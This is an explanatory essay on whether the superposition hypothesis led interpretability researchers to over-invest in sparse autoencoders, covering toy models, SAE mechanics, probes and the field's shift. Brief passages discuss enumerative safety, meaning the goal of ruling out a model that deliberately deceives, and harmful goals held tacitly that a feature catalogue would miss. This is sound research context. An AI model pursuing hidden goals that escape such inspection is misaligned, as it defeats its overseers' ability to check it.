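# Did the superposition story lead interpretability researchers to over-invest in sparse autoencoders?

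## The dispute and the ideas behind it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by breaking its internal computation into parts that a person can understand. In 2023 and 2024 much of the field worked on one tool for this, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small extra network that rewrites each long list of numbers inside a language model as a combination of a few items from a large catalogue. Many of these items match recognisable concepts. Much of the motivation came from superposition, the idea that a network packs more concepts into each list than the list has entries, so researchers must separate the concepts before they can interpret the list.

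In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that SAEs had performed worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. They lowered the priority of their own SAE research and speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in the technique. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was firmer in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast later that year, saying that the field had been "too focused" on SAEs even for people who wanted them only to discover the unexpected. Dan Hendrycks of xAI, quoted in the post *SAE vs. RepE*, criticised Anthropic's emphasis on SAEs and wondered whether a model's operations rest on a neat set of human-understandable concepts.

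Others think the reaction against SAEs has gone too far. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs fall short only on tasks where the researcher already knows which concept to look for, and remain powerful for finding concepts nobody had specified. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, calls the reaction an overcorrection. Sam Marks of Anthropic, replying to the DeepMind post, denied that its main experiment measured how well SAEs break a model into concepts, but granted that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model "probably do have a big update to make".

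In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, challenged the idea of superposition in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study a network's own neurons directly. On this view, the field was trying to solve a problem that networks mostly do not have.

### Activations, features and directions

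A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a part of a one-layer model that has 512 neurons, so each token produces 512 activations there, one per neuron. We can picture this list as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions.

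A feature is a property or concept that the network supposedly represents in those numbers, such as the text being in Arabic or the current word being plural. The word has no agreed exact definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and commits to none of them. Peng and colleagues use "feature" for any single number in a representation and "concept" for the thing a person could describe, so "the SAE found a feature" can be a trivial remark or a large claim, depending on which sense the speaker intends.

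Most of this research assumes that features are directions. The usual example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another represented royalty. When several features are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features this way. Its weak form covers some features, and its strong form covers all the features that matter. There is plenty of evidence for the weak form, but it does not establish the strong form.

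### Neurons that answer to several things

Models would be easiest to interpret if each neuron represented one feature, because researchers could then study them neuron by neuron. Some neurons in image models do respond to only one thing, such as curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known example in the image model InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

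Superposition is one explanation. If features are directions, they need not line up with neurons, and a network can represent more features than it has neurons if it can tolerate some confusion between them. For example, a two-dimensional space can hold three features, A, B and C, whose directions are arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart. Projecting the activation onto a feature's direction gives a reading for that feature. If only A is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 each for B and C. A rectifier, the standard network component that turns negative numbers into zero, removes the two false readings, so the network recovers the correct values of all three features from two numbers.

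If A and B are both present, the same procedure gives 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so each present feature registers at half its true strength. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It causes little error when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from nearly all inputs. If A and B each occur independently in one token in a thousand, they occur together in only one in a million. Interference is also much weaker in high-dimensional spaces than in the plane, because such spaces have room for many more directions than dimensions with every pair almost at right angles.

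Superposition is a hypothesis about why researchers observe polysemantic neurons. A network that stores features in superposition will have such neurons, since each neuron contributes to many directions, but they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues show this with a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common inputs, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the right token for A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of about 0.8 (three quarters of the natural logarithm of 3). If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on both inputs.

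### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, activations are made up of directions that the researcher wants to find, without knowing how many there are or what they mean. Mathematicians had long studied this problem as dictionary learning, which means finding a large set of directions such that each data point is the sum of only a few of them. An SAE does this approximately, using little compute, and can handle very large amounts of data.

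The researcher first runs the language model over a great deal of text and stores the activations from one place in it. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of them. Each activation, x, then goes through the encoder, which multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and sets every negative result to zero:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

W is the matrix, b and c are offsets, and ReLU is the rectifier from the example above. The output f is the wide layer, a list of numbers usually much longer than x. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 for their 512 neurons and studied 4,096 most closely. Each entry of f is called a latent, and nearly all latents should be zero on any given token.

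The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the latents that are not zero. Each latent has its own direction, d, and the decoder adds these up in proportion:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts all the weights and directions to make the following loss as small as possible on average over the data:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the total latent activity. A larger λ gives the penalty more weight, which leads to fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The directions all have length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to match. A common variant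 drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest latents for each token, setting the rest to zero.

The three arrows in the plane show why the penalty is needed. Three evenly spaced arrows cancel out, so an activation that consists of A at strength 1 can also be written as A at strength 2 plus B and C at strength 1 each. Both combinations rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second. Training therefore favors the first, which in this case is the true one.

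The latents that minimise the loss will not always match the language model's own concepts. If A and B often occur together, a fourth direction halfway between them reconstructs the pair with a sparsity penalty of λ, while separate latents for A and B have a penalty of 2λ. The loss then favours a latent for the combination, whether or not the model has any such concept. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the step from "interpretable" to "sparse" was "a very important and weird logical leap", which researchers took because sparsity has a mathematical definition and interpretability does not. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, likewise says that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that a separate test is needed to show whether the SAE has recovered the structure that was there.

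Training an SAE does not label its latents. Someone has to look at the passages that activate a latent most strongly and guess what they share. With thousands or millions of latents, researchers use another language model to compare passages that activate a latent with passages that do not and propose a description. They can then score the description by how well it predicts the latent's activity on other text.

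### How a linear probe differs

A linear probe, by contrast, starts with a concept the researcher has chosen, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The researcher collects labeled examples, and training finds a single direction along which activations for basketball players score high and the rest score low. The usual method is logistic regression, one of the oldest classifiers in statistics, which takes very little compute.

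The main difference is that a probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of, while an SAE needs no labels. For example, Bricken and colleagues' SAE found three separate latents in a one-layer model for Base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that one picks out digits within such strings and another picks out strings that encode ordinary text rather than gibberish. Nobody would have built a labelled dataset for that distinction, because nobody suspected that such a small model represented it.

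SAEs are less precise than probes. A researcher fits a probe's direction to a chosen concept, but the training loss determines an SAE's latents, so a concept the researcher needs may be spread over several latents or missing altogether. Still, a method that needs no list of concepts might supply one. This possibility led to the most ambitious hope for SAEs, enumerative safety, which meant listing all of a model's features and using the list to rule out dangerous behaviour. Marks came to think that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs for roughly this reason.

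To compare the two tools, researchers need a downstream task, meaning one they can describe without mentioning interpretability, such as flagging harmful requests. They also need a baseline, a simpler method that the new one must beat to be worth using. The SAE is usually tested as a sparse probe, a classifier that can use only a few latents. This reintroduces labels, and a linear probe can use everything in the activations to fit them. Smith and colleagues therefore thought it would be unsurprising if the linear probe won on data like its training data, and they cared more about out-of-distribution tests, which use a different kind of data. Another test is steering, in which the researcher adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts one, to change what the model does.

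### From 2022 to 2026

- September 2022: Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, demonstrated superposition in very small networks that they had trained on synthetic data.
- October 2023: Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used an SAE to extract thousands of largely interpretable latents from a one-layer language model, at about the same time as an independent group under Hoagy Cunningham published similar work.
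- 2024: SAEs became what Nanda calls "a bit of a craze", and Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that brought almost every conversation round to the bridge because its makers had turned up a single latent.
- March 2025: Smith and colleagues published their negative results and lowered the priority of SAE research at Google DeepMind.
- December 2025: Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress.
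- December 2026: Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted over the past year from decomposing models completely towards work likely to help safety at once or within 6 to 18 months.

The two companies' announcements look similar but differ in their reasons. SAEs' failure to outperform simpler methods weighed heavily in DeepMind's decision. Lindsey's reasons include that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that real incidents of misbehaviour need investigating. Both make interpretability more urgent but provide little evidence for or against SAEs.

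### The charge as an argument

Over-investing in a method means putting more effort into it than its expected return justified, compared with other uses of that effort. SAEs could have disappointed even if researchers did not over-invest in them, and researchers could have over-invested for reasons unrelated to superposition. The claim that the superposition story led researchers to over-invest in SAEs therefore requires five premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

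1. The superposition story went beyond its evidence. Small networks on synthetic data can show that superposition is possible, and the charge requires that researchers took them to show a good deal more about real language models. If the wider evidence did support the story, then acting on it was reasonable, whatever came of the method.

2. The story moved researchers. They might have taken up SAEs anyway, because of demonstrations like Golden Gate Claude or the enthusiasm of a few mentors. In that case the over-investment could be real and the story would not be its cause.

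3. The method delivered less than researchers had hoped. This depends on the hope. A partial catalogue of concepts is a failure for someone who wanted enumerative safety and may be a success for someone who wanted leads to follow up.

4. Better uses of the effort were available. If every other approach to the same problems was equally weak or weaker, a disappointing method could still have been the right one to work on.

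5. Researchers could have judged this at the time. Expected return depends on what people knew, or could have found out cheaply, when they chose their projects. If the weaknesses of SAEs came to light only through years of work on SAEs, then part of the effort went into finding them.

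## What the toy models showed and what was read into them

The case that researchers over-invested in sparse autoencoders begins with the claim that the superposition story went beyond its evidence. In 2022 the main evidence came from networks small enough to draw on a page. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so nobody can check whether they outnumber its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by generating artificial data from features they had chosen, training a tiny network on it, and examining the directions it learned.

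### The experiment

Each input, x, is a list of n numbers, one per feature. With probability S, the sparsity, a feature is absent and its number is exactly 0. Otherwise it has a random strength between 0 and 1. The list stands for the activity of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The toy network has to compress the n numbers into a shorter list, h, of only m numbers, and then recover the originals:

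h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction in the smaller space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ projects it onto each of these directions in turn, which gives one reading per feature. The network then adds an offset, b, known as the bias, and applies the rectifier. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance, I:

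L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the rectifier, the network is purely linear, and superposition never reduces its overall error. Storing an extra feature lowers the error on that feature, but interference raises the error on the others by at least as much. The network therefore stores only the m most important features, at right angles to one another. With the rectifier, negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is present. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with the rectifier, using 20 features and 5 dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network still stored only five. As the features became sparser, it began to store more of them in superposition, starting with the less important ones. The results were similar with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

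A network with two features and one dimension illustrates the trade-off. It can keep the first feature and drop the second, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is present, the second scheme recovers it perfectly. If both are present, they partly cancel, and each reading is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, both matter equally, and there is no bias. The average loss is then p/3 from dropping a feature and p²/3 from sharing the dimension. For features that occur in one input in a hundred, sharing therefore gives a hundredth of the loss.

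The better choice also depends on importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, dropping the second gives a loss of Ip/3 and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, so dropping is better whenever I is below p/(2 − p). The best weights change abruptly at that threshold. Elhage and colleagues found similar sudden changes in trained networks and called them phase changes, by analogy with water turning to ice.

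### Five features in two dimensions

The opening example in Elhage and colleagues' paper has five features and two dimensions. When the features are always present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

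If the pentagon is regular and its arrows, labelled A to E in order, have length 1, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. Each therefore adds 0.31 to the other's reading when it is present at full strength. Arrows that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.81. If only A is present, at strength 1, the raw readings are 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The rectifier removes the two negative readings but leaves the false positive readings for B and E. A bias of about −0.31 removes those too, but it also lowers A's reading to 0.69.

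| Features present, each at strength 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the neighbours A and B are both present, each raises the other's reading, and both come out exactly right after the bias. When A and C are both present, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.19, and the bias takes it below zero. B lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, which leaves 0.31 after the bias. The output therefore contains B, which was absent, but not A or C, which were present.

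A better decoder could not fix this using only the two compressed numbers. The arrows for A and C add up to an arrow of length 0.62 in B's direction, which is exactly what B alone would produce at strength 0.62. A decoder can only pick the more likely cause, which is B alone when features are sparse.

Five of the ten pairs fail in this way, so the scheme works only if features rarely occur together. With five independent features at 50% sparsity, 84% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. The figure falls to 39% at 80% sparsity, 20% at 90% and 2% at 99%. The geometry is the same throughout, so the scheme's improvement comes entirely from sparsity.

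A trained pentagon is slightly different. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives its exact dimensions for the limiting case in which only one feature is present at a time. The arrows are 1.17 long and the bias is −0.28. A single feature at strength 1 then gives a reading of 1.09, and its two neighbours give false readings of 0.14. Allowing this small amount of noise improves recovery on average. When A and C occur together, their readings are still zero, and B has a false reading of 0.56.

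These shapes are the best solutions, but training does not always find them. With six features in two dimensions, some of Chen and colleagues' runs ended in a square, although the pentagon and hexagon have lower losses. Elhage and colleagues trained each of their two-dimensional networks several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. They add that networks with two dimensions are much harder to optimise than those with three, so this problem may matter less for large networks.

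### From toy networks to real ones

A simple network, trained in an ordinary way on sparse features, will store more features than it has dimensions. This central result is solid, and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic experiments before publication. Elhage and colleagues also showed that a network can compute with features in superposition. They trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Without superposition, it would need two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, and could handle only 20. When the features were sparse enough, every neuron helped compute the absolute values of several features.

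Elhage and colleagues went on to conjecture that real networks "are in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The toy experiments cannot test the assumptions behind this conjecture, because those assumptions were built into the experiments. The experimenters stipulated that the world consists of separate, sparse features, that there are more features than dimensions, and that the network's task is to recover each one. A language model's task is to predict the next token, and whether its internal variables resemble such a list of features is still in dispute. The working definition of a feature does not help much, since it covers any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and Elhage and colleagues admitted that this was slightly circular.

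"Toy Models of Superposition" ends its list of results with the remark that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The researchers expected superposition itself to carry over, along with the mixture of neurons with one meaning and neurons with several. They were much less sure about the geometry, which seemed to them "too elegant to be true" and perhaps peculiar to the toy model. Their discussion of related work adds that a network cannot necessarily use exponentially many features, even though a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles. Having more features also means that more of them are present at once, so at a fixed sparsity, the number that the network can recover accurately grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

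Their main evidence about real networks was that polysemantic neurons look as the theory predicts. In the absolute-value experiment, many neurons had one main feature and several weaker ones. Researchers had seen something similar in language models, where a neuron's strongest activations often share a theme and its weaker ones do not. This resemblance is suggestive, but such neurons can arise in other ways, as Bricken and colleagues' single-neuron example showed. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also cites Lecomte and colleagues' finding that noise or a penalty favouring sparse activity can incidentally give neurons several meanings, even when the network has enough dimensions.

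A better test of the assumption that features are directions came from a language model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. The researchers who trained it found that it kept track of the board, but linear probes failed to recover which squares were black and which were white. This looked like evidence against linear representation. Chris Olah, a co-author of the toy-model paper, suggested that the model might be using different features that were linear. Neel Nanda then found that the model represented each square as "mine" or "the opponent's", which a linear probe could recover. In a comment published with the toy-model paper, Nanda pointed out that the hypothesis had a real chance of failing. The result supports linear directions for one set of features in one small model, but it doesn't show whether that model has more features than dimensions.

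Later papers have mostly described the evidence for superposition accurately. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's account of extracting features from Claude 3 Sonnet, says the toy models show that superposition "definitely occurs in at least some situations". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still presents it as a hypothesis. If researchers overreached, it was more in what they hoped to gain by undoing superposition than in claiming that networks use it.

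### The hope of listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues wanted interpretability to support claims such as "this model will never deliberately deceive anyone". Testing cannot establish this, because a model might deceive only in situations that nobody has tried. They thought a complete list of features, the basic units of a network's computation, might establish it, because researchers could check that no feature produced a given behavior, even one nobody had thought to test for. Elhage saw the potential importance of this idea, called enumerative safety, and Dario Amodei developed it further.

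The check would have to be subtler than confirming that the model has no "deception" feature, because a model that understands people will represent deception, just as a novelist does. A footnote instead proposes the claim that no feature concerned with deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a particular computation.

"Toy Models of Superposition" calls any method that can list all of a network's features a "solution to superposition". In a network with no superposition and one feature per neuron, listing the neurons would list the features. Conversely, anyone who knew all the feature directions could, with high probability, unfold the compressed activations into those of a larger network without superposition. This made superposition look like the main obstacle to using interpretability to guarantee safety.

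In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) restated the plan as a "north star" for Anthropic's research. He called it vague and highly speculative, and said there was a significant chance it wouldn't work. It would also require methods that scale to very large models. The original sources clearly present it as a plan, not a result. The plan depends on much more than superposition being real. The list of features has to be complete, people have to understand the features on it, and nothing important can happen outside it. The toy networks meet the first two conditions only because the experimenters chose the features themselves.

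Elhage and colleagues described three ways out of superposition:

1. **Build models without it.** In the toy networks this takes only a penalty on hidden activity, at the cost of a higher loss. For language models they expected a large cost, because so many useful features are rare. They gave themselves as an example: a model may know of several of the authors, whose names probably turn up in fewer than one in a million tokens. Designs that activate only part of the network at a time might reduce the cost.

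2. **Find the directions afterwards.** This is dictionary learning, which leaves the model untouched. The researcher does not know how many features to look for, and the features it finds are "virtual neurons" that do not correspond to visible parts of the network. The calculation is enormous, with data on millions of neurons over billions of tokens and a dictionary perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer. And by the time it starts, training has already packed the features together as tightly as suited the model.

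3. **Combine the two.** A change to the model might reduce superposition enough to make the remaining features easier to find.

Elhage and colleagues thought all three routes looked very difficult for modern language models and did not choose between them. The toy results therefore gave researchers no particular reason to prefer SAEs. The comments they published include early follow-up work on the first two routes. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer found a way to train toy networks so that each neuron had one meaning, and suggested that in some limits this might not worsen performance. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, built a data set from sparse combinations of known features and trained an SAE that recovered those features almost exactly. Their results on a small language model were inconclusive, which they thought might be because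 their SAEs were too small or had not trained for long enough.

The success on artificial data shows that an SAE can undo superposition when the data have the structure SAEs are designed for. This check was necessary, but like the original toy models, it doesn't show whether real models have that structure.

### Toy models with other assumptions

The results also depend on details that look minor. Redwood Research replaced the original's rectifier with a different activation function and found that the boundaries between dropping, sharing and separating features moved considerably. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly and found an arrangement the paper had missed. When both features are common and important, the best network gives them nearly the same direction and confuses them.

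The loss function matters even more. The original loss penalizes every false reading of an absent feature. If it counted only the error on the feature that was present, a linear network could store any number of features in two dimensions, as long as they occurred one at a time. Each arrow of length 1 would recover its feature perfectly, and false readings of the others would not add to the loss. So the need for a rectifier, and the limit on how tightly features can pack, depend on how much false readings matter, which in a real network depends on what the later layers do with them.

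Another assumption is that features occur independently. Real features are correlated; for example, texts that mention December are more likely than others to mention Christmas. Elhage and colleagues tested simple correlations and found that a network places related features at right angles if it has room, side by side if it has less, and merges them if space is tighter still. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) took this much further in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* by training the same kind of network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage.

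Interference was useful in this setting. When "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", the passage often does contain "Christmas". The network could hardly recover "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but recovered it better in context for 81% of the passages that contained it, because related words such as the band members' surnames raised its reading. The bias and the rectifier suppressed the false positive when those words appeared without "Beatles". The network also arranged the months in a circle, in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages.

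These findings support superposition but change the account of how features are arranged. Prieto and colleagues' network still stored far more words than it had dimensions, and most of the words they tested in an 800-dimensional version still needed the rectifier. But unlike the features in the pentagon, these were not arranged to interfere with each other as little as possible. Their positions carried information. The months, for example, formed a circle, which a catalogue listing them as twelve separate features would leave out.

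Similar circles exist in real language models, and the models use them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found them for days of the week and months of the year. When they moved a model's activations around the circle, its answers to questions about dates changed predictably. This is hard to reconcile with the view that every feature is a single direction, although the circles may be unusual. Among some 2,000 clusters of SAE latents from Mistral 7B, the team saw clearly interesting shapes only for the days and the months. Because they found the circles by grouping these latents, SAEs helped to reveal a weakness in the theory that motivated them.

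### The strong feature hypothesis

In August 2024 Lewis Smith, later the first author of DeepMind's negative results, published an essay on what SAE research took for granted. He accepted superposition and the weak linear representation hypothesis but thought the strong version much more speculative. He also noted that researchers assumed, though they seldom said so, that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Together, the strong version and this assumption imply that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model's whole computation. Smith called this the strong feature hypothesis.

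One part can be true without the other. A network might compute entirely with directions, many of which mean nothing to a person. Smith's example is the counter in a for-loop, the variable that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. The counter has a precise job, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had such a variable and an SAE found it, a researcher who read the passages that activated it most strongly would probably see no pattern and might dismiss it as noise. To understand it, the researcher would need to know the procedure it belonged to.

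Smith had seen a milder form of this problem in his work on small language models. Some latents tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in a particular grammatical task, but they seemed to track something narrower, judging by the passages that activated them most strongly. He concluded that a feature's meaning lies in how the network uses it, and that this use may vary with context.

He also doubted that the world divides into simple concepts in only one way. "Dog" might be a simple concept or a compound of breeds. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. An SAE with nine latents may learn "red circle", "blue square" and the other combinations instead of the six features the model uses. In the extreme case, an SAE could have one latent for every example in its training data, and its list of latents would be perfectly detailed without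 explaining anything.

The essay's deeper objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A spreadsheet cell that contains a price represents it explicitly. A system represents something tacitly if it behaves in the right way but no part of it stands for that thing. Smith applied this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. It may prefer a move because a search through many possible continuations favoured it, and no part of the system may record that reason. Likewise, many animals behave as though they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, but nothing inside them represents that goal. If a language model pursued a harmful goal in this way, a complete list of its explicit features would not include the goal.

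This shows that tacit goals are possible, but not that language models have them. AlphaZero's search runs outside its neural network, and Smith himself would have been fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. The objection is therefore mild for someone who uses SAEs to look for examples of worrying features, but much more serious for enumerative safety, which has to rule out tacit goals to provide a guarantee.

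A related objection is that a model cannot explicitly represent everything it does. Suppose it recognises Arabic by activating an Arabic feature. Some mechanism must determine when to activate that feature. If that mechanism uses another explicit representation, the same question arises again, and the series can end only in a mechanism that works without an explicit representation of what it does. An Arabic latent might respond only to the letters of the alphabet, or it might be sensitive to grammar, and the label "Arabic" would fit either case. A defender can reply that the series ends harmlessly in the network's weights and input tokens, and that Elhage and colleagues always meant to study the circuits between features as well. That seems right, but a defender who says this accepts that a list of features is only part of the explanation.

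It is harder to say who believed the strong feature hypothesis. Smith granted that many researchers probably held more nuanced views and that he could not tell how many would defend it outright, but he thought the field's plans and methods relied on it. He cited the proposal to list every feature and check whether each was safe, and the habit of judging a latent by whether the examples that activated it most made sense to a reader. He also read a diagram in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) as stating the view. This is reasonable evidence of an unexamined assumption, but it does not show how much of the work would have been different without it.

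Smith, who was working on SAEs himself at the time, also granted that they can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false, because they probably need only superposition and the weak version. The first premise of the charge therefore applies only to researchers who hoped for a complete catalogue of a model's concepts. They needed the strong hypothesis, and the toy models had provided no evidence for it. Researchers who wanted to find only some of the concepts were relying on claims with decent support.

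One reader of the essay doubted that existing techniques could distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people cannot understand. Smith agreed the hypothesis was hard to test by itself and thought designing such tests should be a higher priority. In a later review of the essay, he decided he had been too cautious. The title had said the hypothesis could be wrong, and he now thought "is wrong" would have been better. He thought the regress objection was probably fatal to any version in which each feature has a single human meaning. A more modest version, in which directions are a network's main internal format but may not make sense to people, seemed easier to defend, although he doubted that too.

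## Why so many researchers took up sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues set out three ways of dealing with superposition and did not choose between them. By 2024 a large part of the field was working on one of the three, dictionary learning with SAEs. The superposition story led researchers to over-invest only if it was a substantial cause of that shift, though it need not be the only one. If about as many researchers would have taken up SAEs without it, something else caused any over-investment.

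### How large the shift was

Most accounts of the shift come from people who took part in it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the craze lasted for most of 2024, and the abstract of Nanda's conference talk *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the method as "a big focus" of recent work. Smith wrote in August 2024 that finding linear features had quickly become the dominant paradigm and was absorbing quite a large pool of the field's talent and resources. Both were working on SAEs and could see what their colleagues were doing, but they reported impressions and gave no counts.

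The best figures are for computing. In July 2024 DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models, so that other researchers would not have to train their own. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the accompanying paper, reports more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, each SAE trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Nanda said on the podcast that the project took about as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The paper gives "over 20%" of GPT-3's training compute, so Nanda was either speaking loosely or counting experiments that the paper left out.

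Google DeepMind's announcement (2024) put the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, which agrees with the paper's figure of about 20% of GPT-3's training compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion parameters and trained on 8 trillion tokens, for a total of 4.3 × 10²³ operations. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, for a total of 3.2 × 10²³, and 15% of the first total is about 20% of the second. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22 million gigabytes. Nanda granted that such numbers were unremarkable for AI in general but said that interpretability teams never did that kind of thing. He added that Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further in some of their papers.

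A team can spend on this scale without being enthusiastic about SAEs. In December 2025, nine months after it lowered the priority of SAE research, the same team released a second collection, for which Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data. The collection covers the newer Gemma 3 models, with SAEs for every layer and other tools. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that it had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools. It evidently thought SAEs were still worth supplying to other people, but no longer worth much of its own research time.

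Counts of papers are harder to use. Of the 138 studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed, 1 is from 2023, 18 are from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. They date each study by the version they cite, so a preprint from 2024 that reached a conference in 2025 counts towards 2025, and some of the studies counted in 2025 were probably done during the craze. They warn against reading the figures as a growth curve.

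The whole field was also growing, so the number of SAE papers would have risen even if their share had not. The evidence of this growth is not specific to SAEs. Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 members in April 2024, ten of them hired in 2023. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* announced the field's first academic workshop and called it a lagging indicator of growing legitimacy. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a report on interviews about AI risk, lists mechanistic interpretability among the research directions that most excited interviewees.

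Mentored projects might give a better count. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, supported about 90 scholars and 40 mentors in summer 2024. Its profile of Adam Karvonen describes his work with Can Rager on evaluating SAEs, supervised by Nanda. Its profile of Anish Mudide describes a design for SAEs that need less compute, which he developed under Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford. SAE projects therefore extended beyond Nanda's group, but two profiles cannot show how many of the 90 scholars chose them. Nobody seems to have published the share of new interpretability projects that used SAEs in each month, which would be the most useful figure.

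The shift was therefore real and, for a small field, expensive. Anyone who gives a precise percentage is guessing.

### From the theory to the method

The best evidence that the superposition story mattered comes from Anthropic's 2023 paper "Towards Monosemanticity", in which Bricken and colleagues explained their choice of method before anyone was arguing about whether it had been a mistake. They start from superposition, list three earlier proposed ways of dealing with it, and report that they tried all three.

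The team had put a lot of work into building models without superposition. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. Individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things, for the reason shown in their single-neuron example. The team concluded that this approach would not work for language models and turned to dictionary learning.

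Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs because the standard dictionary-learning algorithms had problems with overfitting and, they worried, might be too powerful. Such algorithms might extract features that are present in the activations but that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE resembles one of the model's own layers, so it should be able to recover roughly what the model can. It also trains easily on billions of examples. Bricken and colleagues add that Hoagy Cunningham's independent group had also begun its work on SAEs in response to the toy-model paper. Both of the papers that started the surge of interest in SAEs therefore grew out of the superposition story.

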